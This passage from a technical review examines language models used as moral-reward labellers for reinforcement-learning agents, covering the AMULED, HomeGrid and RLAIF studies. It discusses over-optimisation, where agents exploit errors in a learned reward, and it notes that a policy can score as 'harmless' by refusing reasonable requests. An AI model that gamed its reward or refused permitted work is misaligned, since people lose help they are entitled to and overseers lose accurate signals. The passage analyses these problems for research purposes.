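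A model that agrees with people on one kind of ethical question may not agree with them on another, so testing only one kind can make an unreliable model look reliable. The three models matched people on 91% to 94% of commonsense items but only 82% to 88% of justice items. Gemma 12B, a smaller open model, matched people on 91% of commonsense items but only 50.5% of choices about overall welfare, which is no better than chance.

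Models and people also gave different reasons for the same verdict. In one item, a driver is asked whether he should pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to paying the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

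The difference could matter when a reward model extends the labels to new cases. Suppose the driver says, "No, because I stole this car and the booth takes cards." A labeller who checks whether the excuse is relevant should now accept it, but one who reacts to the theft would still reject it. Both would reject the original excuse, so labels on that item can't show which approach a labeller used. A model's stated reason doesn't prove how it reached its verdict either.

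*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports a more favourable result on a task close to Sagar's. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick labelled which moral foundations were present in more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. The researchers estimated the correct labels by applying a version of the Dawid–Skene model to annotations from nearly 700 people. The language models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral content on average, while people missed 52.7%, but they raised false alarms on 16.1% of texts without it, compared with 10.1% for people.

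False alarms matter more when what the labeller is looking for is rare. If 50 of 1,000 events involve disloyalty, a labeller with the models' average error rates would catch about 40 of them but also flag about 153 innocent events. A labeller with the human error rates would catch about 24 and flag about 96 innocent events. In both cases, about four flags in five are wrong, so an agent that loses points for every flag would mostly lose them for harmless acts. A moral reward also requires deciding what is right, which is a different task from recognising moral language.

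*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' moral advice and justifications seemed to people at least as good as those of professional ethicists. This is evidence that people find the advice convincing, but a fluent argument can be convincing and still be mistaken.

### Cases on which people disagree

In 2025, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* measured how much worse models do when people disagree. It used 1,618 real dilemmas, with an average of 32 human verdicts each, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers had a model rewrite the posts to make them harder to recognise from training data, then asked ten models for as many verdicts as people had given. They compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the models with the share from people.

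The best single models, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini, were off by 25 percentage points on average, and the Claude models by 28. By the break-even calculation, a model that is off by 25 points is about as accurate as four human labels on each case, however many times the designer queries it. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models were off by 34 points. When opinion is evenly split, a model that far off gives one of the two verdicts about 84% of the time. Sampling error explains only part of the gap, because two random groups of 32 people from an evenly split population would differ by about 10 points on average.

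The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. A hundred such answers repeat much the same view, so a designer who averages them may mistake the result for a poll.

A model's repeated answers can be harsher than human opinion as well as less varied. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how people and models rated individuals described in short scenarios. For one such individual, the median human rating was 3.5 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and people's ratings varied widely. The median was 3 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers clustered near the bottom of the scale. A reward based on Claude's ratings would have penalised this individual much more than most people would.

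Newer models may not fix these errors. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 finding that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more capable models from every major provider moved further from its human baseline. Its author calls the results preliminary because the study used a small sample of questions and answers and only one group of human respondents. Newer models have since replaced the ones both papers used, so a designer has to test the particular model that will supply the labels.

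### Differences between cultures and languages

A model's labels can also favour one population's values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) had models answer survey questions as a "typical person" and placed the answers on a standard map of the world's values. The answers fell among Catholic European countries and clustered much more tightly than those of real people. An agent trained on such labels but used elsewhere would follow the wrong population's values.

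Models trained specifically on moral judgments can have the same problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, which was trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments. That is far more labels than most designers will ever have, but they came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States.

Translating the prompt can also change the labels. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which models matched human judgments well in some languages and poorly in others. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which compares moral reasoning across languages, warns that these differences are in the model's behaviour and don't show that a community has a fixed moral outlook.

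A designer might instead ask the model to answer as a particular kind of person. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, GPT models did slightly worse when prompts specified a person's age and gender. Prompts based on the values people mentioned worked much better, but they require human data.

### Wording and the order of options

A label can also depend on morally irrelevant details. *StereoTales* (2026) cites research in which models showed a "yes–no" bias that reversed their verdicts when the question was rephrased. For example, a model that leans towards "no" might give that answer both when asked whether a robot may wake a baby and when asked whether it must leave the baby asleep. The first answer forbids waking the baby, and the second permits it. If the designer uses one wording throughout, the same bias affects every label.

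The same research found that models were more biased than people towards doing nothing. A moral reward learned from their labels would share this bias, so it could penalize a robot too little for ignoring a crying baby and too much for waking a sleeping one.

Models differ in how sensitive they are to wording. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to choose between two patients or take a third option, which it worded as "decide randomly", "flip a coin", "leave it to chance" or "decline to choose". Llama 3.3 70B was the most sensitive to the wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the third option every time, however it was worded, so a designer could not have learned from their consistent answers which patient they favoured.

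*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two wordings of a question can reasonably mean different things, different answers to them are not evidence of failure. A good labeller should also respond to morally relevant changes, such as whether the baby is ill. People's moral judgments shift with wording and order too, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* considers it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models than in people.

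Order effects are easier to measure, because swapping two options doesn't change the question's meaning. Ding shuffled the four options in 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content across orderings for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if position made no difference.

### Swapping the order as a check

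The simplest check is to ask about each pair twice, swapping the order of the options the second time. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this check in RL-SaLLM-F, a method for training simulated robot arms. GPT-4o mini read two movements as lists of coordinates and chose the one that better served the task. If it chose a different movement after the swap, the researchers discarded the pair. They measured accuracy against the task's built-in reward, so these are not moral labels, but the check would work the same way for moral labels.

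Adding only this check to a basic version of the button-pressing task raised label accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8%. The next table compares the full method on four tasks with a version without the check. It also gives a rough prediction of the check's effect if the errors in the two answers were independent.

| Task | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Predicted accuracy | Pairs discarded | Predicted discards |
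|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 63% | 72% | 74% | 37% | 47% |
| Open a door | 60% | 65% | 69% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlock a door | 66% | 72% | 79% | 34% | 45% |
| Pull a handle | 61% | 68% | 71% | 37% | 48% |

If each answer is right with probability C, two independent answers conflict with probability 2C(1−C), and the pairs on which they agree have an accuracy of C²/(C² + (1−C)²). In all four tasks, the model contradicted itself less often than these formulas predict and accuracy improved less, probably because the model made some of the same mistakes in both orders. The comparison is only approximate because the two versions trained separately and labelled different movements.

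The check also doubles the number of queries. By the earlier measure of how much information random flips remove, asking once about each of twice as many pairs would have been at least as informative in all four tasks, provided the designer randomised the order and corrected for the errors. But Tu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model that did not correct for errors, and their agents did worse without the check.

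Discarding the pairs to which the language model gives contradictory labels can leave moral dilemmas unlabelled, as can removing the less certain human labels. Tu and colleagues tried recording these pairs as ties, but found that this harmed the reward model, especially early in training, when the language model often couldn't tell two poor movements apart. But a tie may be the right label in a moral dilemma, so a designer might want to send these pairs to people instead.

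They also had the model imagine a better movement than either of the two it had compared, and added each imagined movement to the training data as the preferred option. On the button-pressing task, this raised average label accuracy from 64.8% to 72.3%, apparently because the robot improved and began producing movements that were easier to compare. A moral version of this method could have the model describe a kinder way to act, but if the model misjudges what is kind, these examples will reinforce the mistake.

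Asking the model to reason in writing before it answers is another inexpensive check. In Ding's experiments, this reduced the share of GPT-4.1 mini's highly consistent answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%. This is a useful gain, but highly consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Asking several models

Different language models often make the same mistakes, which limits the advantage of a vote among them over repeated answers from one model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

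A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If n models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. At ρ = 0.5, fifteen models are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority often chose the same plausible wrong answer.

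A panel of models can still help estimate how opinion divides. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, drawing verdicts from all ten models reduced the average error from 25 points to 22, because the models didn't all favour the same side. On the most divisive dilemmas, the panel was still off by about 30 points.

Choosing the best model instead of polling all of them requires an answer key. Colombian law has one, but for moral labels the nearest substitute is a sample of human judgments, and a small sample can reveal only large differences between models. If a model matches people on 89% of 150 cases, its true agreement rate could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. The three leading models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* differ by far less than that.

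## A case study of an agent trained on a language model's moral labels

Dubey and colleagues built a method called AMULED around Finding Milk. An agent first learns its task, then trains further on a language model's moral labels. In *AMULED* (2026), the journal version of their 2025 preprint, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan report results from 50 runs of each set-up. They use the simulator's own counts of babies woken, cars hit and people rescued. This is a more independent test than Sagar's, which scored agents with the same labels that had guided them.

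### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the agent trains on the task reward alone for 500,000 steps. This produces the base agent, which finds the milk quickly and ignores the babies.

In the second stage, a copy of the base agent trains on a new reward:

$$r = -\lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + r_{\text{moral}}(s,a)$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, but here it penalises the new policy for departing from the base policy. If the base agent moves right 90% of the time in some state and the new agent does so 10% of the time, the penalty is 1.76λ. The task reward is no longer included, so this penalty is the main thing that keeps the robot looking for milk. It applies to any departure from the base agent's habits, whether or not those habits help with the task. If the base agent has settled on a shortest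 route that wakes babies, the penalty discourages switching to an equally short one that doesn't.

The moral term comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. The model evaluates each situation from five ethical standpoints: consequentialism (outcomes), deontology (duties and rules), virtue ethics (character), care ethics (relationships), and social justice (fairness). Each prompt describes all five but gives full weight to one and none to the others. The model writes out its reasoning and returns a probability for each available move. Dubey and colleagues set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, so repeating a question would usually produce the same label.

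The prompt for Finding Milk includes the coordinates of the robot, the milk, the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby, along with an instruction to consider whether each move disturbs sleeping babies or pacifies crying ones. The designers didn't have to assign a number to waking a baby, but they did tell the model that it mattered. The experiment therefore tests the model's ability to apply a moral consideration to particular moves more than its ability to notice one.

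The probabilities must add up to 1 across the moves, so they show which move is best but not which moves are permissible. The same is true of the single-best-action version of policy shaping. The probabilities are also never negative, so they give the robot some incentive to take a longer walk unless the divergence penalty outweighs them.

### Merging the standpoints

An agent trained on several ethical theories at once needs a way to trade one theory's reward against another's, even when the rewards have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman ran into this problem in simple environments in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). AMULED avoids it by representing every standpoint's view as probabilities. The drawback is that each standpoint has the same total probability to distribute, whether it treats waking a baby as a grave wrong or a minor nuisance.

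The merging rule comes from research on combining readings from several sensors. It starts by measuring how far apart each pair of standpoints is, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(m_i, m_k) = H\!\left(\frac{m_i+m_k}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(m_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(m_k)$$

Here mᵢ is the list of probabilities from standpoint i. H is entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the moves, which is zero when one move has all the probability and largest when all moves are equally likely. The divergence is zero when two standpoints have the same probabilities.

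Next, each standpoint gets a weight. If d̄ᵢ is its average divergence from the other four, then

$$w_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\bar d_i}\, e^{H(m_i)}$$

and the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The first factor, called credibility, favours standpoints that agree with the rest. The second favours standpoints that are undecided. With four moves, a standpoint that rates them all equally gets four times as much from this factor as one that is certain.

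The weights produce a weighted average m̄, and Dempster's rule then sharpens it. When all the probability is on single moves, this rule combines two lists by multiplying them move by move and rescaling the products to sum to 1. AMULED combines the weighted average with itself four times, which gives

$$r_{\text{moral}}(a) = \frac{\bar m(a)^5}{\sum_b \bar m(b)^5}$$

When there are two moves to choose from, this rule is the policy-shaping formula for five net votes with reliability C = m̄. An average of 0.7 becomes a reward of 0.986, just as five net votes at C = 0.7 give a probability of 98.6%. The rule therefore treats the five answers as independent evidence, even though they come from the same model reading the same description.

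### Two moves, four ways of merging

Suppose the robot has an empty square above it and a sleeping baby to its right, with a crying baby beyond the sleeping one. Under the consequentialist, virtue and social justice standpoints, going right is slightly better because it leads to the crying baby, so moving up gets a probability of 0.45 from each. Moving up gets 0.9 under the deontological and care standpoints, where waking the sleeping baby counts against going right.

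The divergence is 0.124 between standpoints in different groups and zero within a group. Each of the three lukewarm standpoints has an average divergence of 0.062 from the others, and each of the two objectors has 0.093. Credibility alone therefore gives each lukewarm standpoint 1.5 times the weight of an objector. The lukewarm standpoints also have a higher entropy factor, 1.99 compared with 1.38 for the objectors. The final weights are 0.255 for each lukewarm standpoint and 0.118 for each objector, which give a weighted average of 0.5563 for moving up. Dempster's rule raises this to 0.76.

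| Merging rule | Reward for moving up | Reward for waking the baby |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: the most popular move gets 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Maximum belief: each move's highest probability, rescaled | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| AMULED | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Majority vote rewards waking the baby because it does not account for how strongly two of the standpoints oppose it. AMULED favours leaving the baby asleep, but it gives each of those two standpoints less than half the weight of a lukewarm one. If all five standpoints had equal weight, the average would be 0.63 and Dempster's rule would raise it to 0.93.

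Giving outliers less weight makes sense for sensors, because there is a true reading and a sensor that differs from the others is probably faulty. A moral standpoint that differs from the others may be mistaken, but it may also be the only one that properly accounts for an important consideration. Giving a standpoint less weight because its answer is clear is even harder to justify.

### Results in Finding Milk

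Dubey and colleagues compare AMULED with the base agent and two others. One trained from the start with the hand-written +1 and −1 rewards. The other trained on what the paper calls "human" feedback, which came not from people but from a program that follows ethical rules with some randomness. This agent's moral reward was the probability that the program would take the same action.

| Agent | Steps to milk | Crying babies comforted, of 5 | Sleeping babies woken, of 6 |
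|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Hand-written reward | 14.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| "Human" feedback | 14.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

Compared with the base agent, AMULED woke 84% fewer sleeping babies and comforted almost one more crying baby per run, with hardly any extra walking. The agent trained on the hand-written reward did better, since it woke none.

The abstract's figure of "63.1% more crying babies attended" is relative to the agent with "human" feedback, not the base agent. The abstract also reports a 5.1% increase in path length, but in the table AMULED takes a shorter path than the agent with "human" feedback, though the difference was not statistically significant.

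The "human" feedback is a weak comparison. The agent trained on it comforted fewer crying babies than the base agent, which had no moral training. Feedback from a person who wanted the robot to comfort babies would presumably have worked better, so AMULED's lead over the "human"-feedback agent doesn't show that a language model gives better moral labels than people do.

### Driving and Rescuing

Wu and Lin devised the second task, which puts morality in direct conflict with the agent's main goal. A car drives along a five-lane road for 300 time steps, moving faster than the traffic. Elderly women are trapped in some of the lanes, and the car rescues one by driving through her position, which takes no time. At each step, the car can stay in its lane or steer left or right. Its first priority is to avoid collisions, but it should also rescue as many women as possible and change lanes as little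 as possible. It sees only the distance to the nearest car and the nearest woman in its own lane and the lanes on either side.

In Finding Milk, a good route can satisfy every goal at once, but here the agent may need to rescue a woman in a lane where another car is too close. Wu and Lin note that the agent can rescue someone only by steering towards her, so more rescues inevitably bring more collisions.

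The language model gets more help with this task because the prompt includes both the distances and their consequences. For example, it includes the facts that a car one unit away in the left lane will cause a collision and that a woman three units away is close enough to rescue. The alternative, a hand-written reward, gives 400 points for each rescue and 20 for each step without a lane change.

| Agent | Collisions | Lane changes | Women rescued |
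|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 1.0 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| Hand-written reward | 12.5 | 167.1 | 19.1 |
| "Human" feedback | 4.1 | 52.9 | 9.8 |
| AMULED | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |

AMULED rescued 7.7 more women than the base agent, but it had one more collision and made 38 more lane changes. With the hand-written reward, the agent rescued 13.2 more women than the base agent but had 11.5 more collisions. AMULED's balance looks much better, though it still doubled the number of collisions, and avoiding collisions was the primary goal. The abstract's claim that ethical behaviour improved "without substantially degrading task performance" therefore depends on how bad a collision is. The simulation can't show this because it records neither injuries nor damage.

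The comparison with the hand-written reward is also uneven. The agent given that reward trained on all of it from the start, while AMULED started from a competent driving policy and was penalized for straying from it. Some of AMULED's restraint may come from this penalty rather than from the moral labels. A fairer test would train the hand-written-reward agent in the same two stages and try bonuses smaller than 400.

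### Which parts of the method matter

Dubey and colleagues repeated both tasks with other merging rules and other language models. The first row below shows standard AMULED, which uses GPT-4o-mini. The next three rows use other merging rules with GPT-4o-mini, and the last three use the standard rule with other models.

| Version | Steps to milk | Crying babies comforted | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Lane changes | Women rescued |
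|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMULED | 14.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 54.2 | 13.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 13.5 |
| Maximum belief | 14.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Plain average | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.6 | 12.2 |
| Mistral NeMo (12B) | 14.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 67.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 130.3 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 12.2 |

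The paper says that its merging rule outperforms voting and averaging, but the evidence is thin. Majority vote differed significantly from AMULED on only one of the six measures, lane changes, where majority vote did better. The plain average was clearly worse in Finding Milk. In driving, it matched AMULED on collisions, did not differ significantly on rescues, and led to far fewer lane changes. A designer could reasonably start with majority vote, which is much easier to explain and check.

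Merging the standpoints did help in driving. Agents trained on a single standpoint averaged between 3.5 collisions (care ethics) and 8.7 (consequentialism), while agents trained with any of the four merging rules averaged fewer than 3. Every standpoint gives good reason to avoid a crash, so these collisions probably reflect mistakes about traffic more than differences in values. If the five prompts lead to somewhat different mistakes, merging their labels removes some of the error, as merging labels from five different people would. In Finding Milk, by contrast, the agent trained on care ethics alone did as well as those trained on merged standpoints, comforting an average of 5.0 crying babies and waking 0.6 sleeping ones.

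The agent also behaved differently under each single standpoint. It tended towards inaction on the road under consequentialism, making only 11.9 lane changes and 6.9 rescues. Under virtue ethics, it made 14.7 rescues but 74.5 lane changes.

Naming the standpoints in the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt only told GPT-4o-mini to behave as a moral agent, the trained robot woke 3.0 sleeping babies, five times as many as with AMULED, and comforted only 3.4 crying ones. The driving agent had 7.4 collisions and 9.2 rescues. A designer who doesn't specify a standpoint can't assume that the model will default to a sensible one.

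The choice of language model mattered even more than the merging rule. The driving agents trained with the four models rescued similar numbers of women, between 12.2 and 13.7, but their collisions ranged from 2.0 to 16.1. Llama 3.1 8B would look like the best labeller if only rescues were counted, but its agent crashed eight times as often as AMULED's. A test of a moral reward therefore has to measure the harm an agent does as well as its good deeds.

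### A model that saw the baby and walked into it

Some of AMULED's remaining errors in Finding Milk came from GPT-4o-mini's poor spatial reasoning. In some answers, the model correctly identified a sleeping baby to the right and wrote that waking it would go against its moral goals. It then chose to go right because that brought the robot closer to the milk, although going up would also have brought it closer without waking anyone. Dubey and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a larger model, handled a similar prompt better.

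The moral principle and the description of the room in such an answer are both sound, but the label is wrong. Checking the model's values with questions about babies in general would not reveal the problem, and repeating the prompt would not help much at temperature zero. A simpler safeguard would be to have the program state which square each move leads to and who is on it, as the driving prompt does for cars, so that the model only has to judge the moves.

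Dubey and colleagues conclude that their approach is sensitive to how well the model reasons and to the availability of feedback samples. The comparison of models partly supports the point about reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B caused far fewer collisions and woke fewer babies than the smaller Llama model, but it took 20 steps to reach the milk compared with 14.1, and the researchers report that it failed to reach the milk consistently. The incentive for longer walks may have contributed, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. A model that reasons better can thus still produce a worse reward for the task. All four models date from 2024 and are far behind today's leading ones, so the same errors may now be rarer.

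The experiment doesn't show how the amount of feedback affects the agent, because nobody varied the number of labels. The paper's warning that human samples may be too sparse is reasonable, given the million state-action pairs in a version of Finding Milk with movable babies. But the simulated labeller was a program that could give a probability for any action in any state, as often as training required, so sparse feedback can't explain why the agent trained on it did worse. In the driving task, that agent rescued fewer women than the simulated people did, which suggests that the trained policy didn't fully reflect the labels.

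A researcher could test the warning by having the simulated labeller judge 1%, 10% and then all of the state-action pairs, training a reward model on each set, and comparing the resulting agents with AMULED. Adding errors to the simulated labels would show how much accuracy the designer could give up in exchange for more labels. Replacing the program with people would show whether GPT-4o-mini's labels match human judgment. Dubey and colleagues describe this as a next step, using ratings from ordinary participants and ethicists. For now, they recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes uses and as a complement to human oversight.

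The results show that a language model's probabilities can substantially change an agent's behaviour without anyone assigning points to each good or bad act, but they provide little evidence about how the model's labels compare with human ones.

### HomeGrid: a robot, a piece of fruit and a cat

A smaller experiment, in Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, tested whether a language model could identify the moral problem without a hint. It used HomeGrid, a simulated home on a 14 by 12 grid. A robot has to reach a piece of fruit, and a cat lies somewhere between them. If the robot moves over the cat, the cat dies and leaves a bloodstain.

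An agent trained only to find the fruit quickly reached it in 99.0% of 10,000 episodes, but the cat survived in 37.6%. Whittingham sent the images from these episodes to GPT-4o-mini and asked what had happened and whether the robot's actions aligned with human values. The prompt did not mention the cat. The 10,000 labels cost $20, or 0.2 cents each, compared with almost 3 cents for a quick human answer in the kidney studies.

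| What happened | Episodes | Labelled aligned | Labelled not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat survived | 3,760 | 3,748 | 12 |
| Cat died | 6,240 | 188 | 6,052 |

The labels were right 98% of the time, but nearly all the errors were missed deaths, which are more dangerous than false alarms. In many of the 188 missed deaths, the model mistook the bloodstain for a spill that the robot might be cleaning up. This error is systematic because the model tends to misread the same picture in the same way. With an earlier prompt about whether the actions "violate human values", the model labeled almost every episode as a violation, which made its labels useless for training.

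Training the agent took about a million episodes, and labelling each one directly would have cost thousands of dollars. Whittingham therefore trained a reward model on 8,000 of the labels. On the other 2,000 labelled episodes, it predicted GPT-4o-mini's label correctly 97.6% of the time. A rule that labelled every episode in which the cat died as immoral would have matched 98% of all the labels, so the reward model may have learned that rule without reproducing most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. This is plausible because GPT-4o-mini received pictures with a red stain, whereas the reward model received a plain grid that marked the positions of the robot, the fruit and the cat. When the cause of a labeller's recurring error is missing from the reward model's input, the error can be effectively random for the reward model, and more labels then help to remove it.

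The agent could earn the task reward only if the learned moral reward model approved of the episode. Otherwise it got nothing, even if it had found the fruit. It got a small reward for an approved episode in which it ran out of time, so that sparing the cat was still rewarded when it couldn't finish the task.

| Agent | Cat survived | Fruit found | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37.6% | 99.0% | 11.5 |
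| After one round with the moral reward | 93.6% | 89.9% | 20.7 |
| After two rounds | 96.9% | 94.1% | 17.2 |

The second round raised the reward for harmless failure, reduced the penalty for slow success, and added training time, so the table can't show which change helped. The final agent still killed the cat in about 3% of episodes. Whittingham suggests that better reward settings or longer training would reduce this.

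In HomeGrid, the cat lay between the robot and the fruit, so 62% of the labelled episodes contained a death, and the reward model was trained on thousands of examples of both outcomes. Such coverage would be harder to get in a real home, where these accidents would be rare and 10,000 ordinary episodes might contain none. The training examples also included only one kind of victim, and Whittingham warns that an agent trained this way might not spare a dog.

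## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned moral reward

During training, an agent tries many actions and shifts towards those with the highest learned reward. Some of these actions are good, while others score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Training reinforces both, so an error that is rare among all possible actions can be common among those the agent chooses.

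Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible routes, 10 of them excellent and 990 ordinary. The reward model correctly gives its top score to all 10 excellent routes, but also wrongly gives it to 2% of the ordinary ones, or about 20 routes. It scores 98% of the routes correctly, yet two-thirds of the routes with the top score are ordinary.

### Small errors and large ones

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case. The learned reward is the true reward X plus an independent random error Z. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected true reward of an action with learned reward x̂ is

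$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the errors in a learned reward vary as much as the true reward does, half of any high learned reward is error. Optimising harder still helps, because the true reward continues to rise, half as fast as the learned one.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model scores 99 routes in 100 perfectly but gives the other one 10 points instead of its true −3, perhaps because it crosses a part of the room that nobody labelled. The table compares the two cases when the robot takes the highest-scoring of N randomly chosen routes. Except for the badly scored routes, the true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

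| Routes compared (N) | Random errors: learned reward | Random errors: true reward | Rare large errors: learned reward | Rare large errors: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 | −3.0 |

When the learned reward has rare large errors, choosing the highest-scoring of 10 routes is better than taking one at random, but choosing from 100 is worse. A set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one route scored far too high, and such a route is always chosen when present. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. A designer who watches only the learned reward will think training is going well.

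### How labels and model size affect over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with human judgments would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

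They measured the amount of optimisation by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised policy from the original one. They used two methods: reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With d = √D, the true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

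Here α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly errors reduce it. Under the best-of-N formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

More labels and larger reward models raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

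Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because its true reward started higher, but the true reward of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Designers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising divergence from the starting policy, as AMULED does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not produce a higher true reward at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Designers still have to decide how far the policy should move.

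Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate that decision to the number of labels. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers suits any given prompt. After n comparisons, a policy with divergence D can improve on the original by at most

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\; \ln(1+2pn)\}}$$

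The logarithm comes from choosing the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 ln m) above the average, and n comparisons cover at most 2n answers. Labelling more answers therefore raises the expected quality of the best one only slowly.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and with the number of comparisons, n, ranging from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest learned reward model, a curve based on √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 80.3% for one based on √n. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln n) by only 40%. A curve based on ln n explained almost as much of the variation, 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The slow growth also persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

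The bound also suggests how far to optimise. D should grow roughly in line with ln n, so doubling the number of labels justifies increasing D by about 0.7. But the researchers tested this rule only on best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, not on trained policies.

In both studies, the true reward is the labeller's judgment. The experiments therefore show what happens when a reward model learns that judgment imperfectly, but not when the judgment itself is wrong. If a language model consistently labels a reckless act as caring, as Sagar's did with the warnings in *Enchanter*, using more labels and a larger reward model will only make the agent learn that mistake more reliably.

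### Comparing RLHF and RLAIF

Researchers can test how much a language model's labelling errors matter in practice by training one policy on human labels and another on the model's labels, then asking people to judge both. Lee, Phatale and colleagues did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023. The largest model labelled pairs of answers, and the smallest served as the policy. The researchers compared both trained policies with the smallest model after supervised training only.

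| Task and measure | Supervised only | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the supervised model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the supervised model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The two methods did about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, but RLAIF did significantly better on harmless dialogue, the task closest to a moral reward. This is surprising, because the language model agreed with the human labels on at most 72% of the harmlessness comparisons. The human labels may have contained many random errors, in which case disagreeing with them was not always a mistake. The measure may also have favoured RLAIF. People judged only whether each reply was harmless, so a policy could score well by refusing more requests, including reasonable ones.

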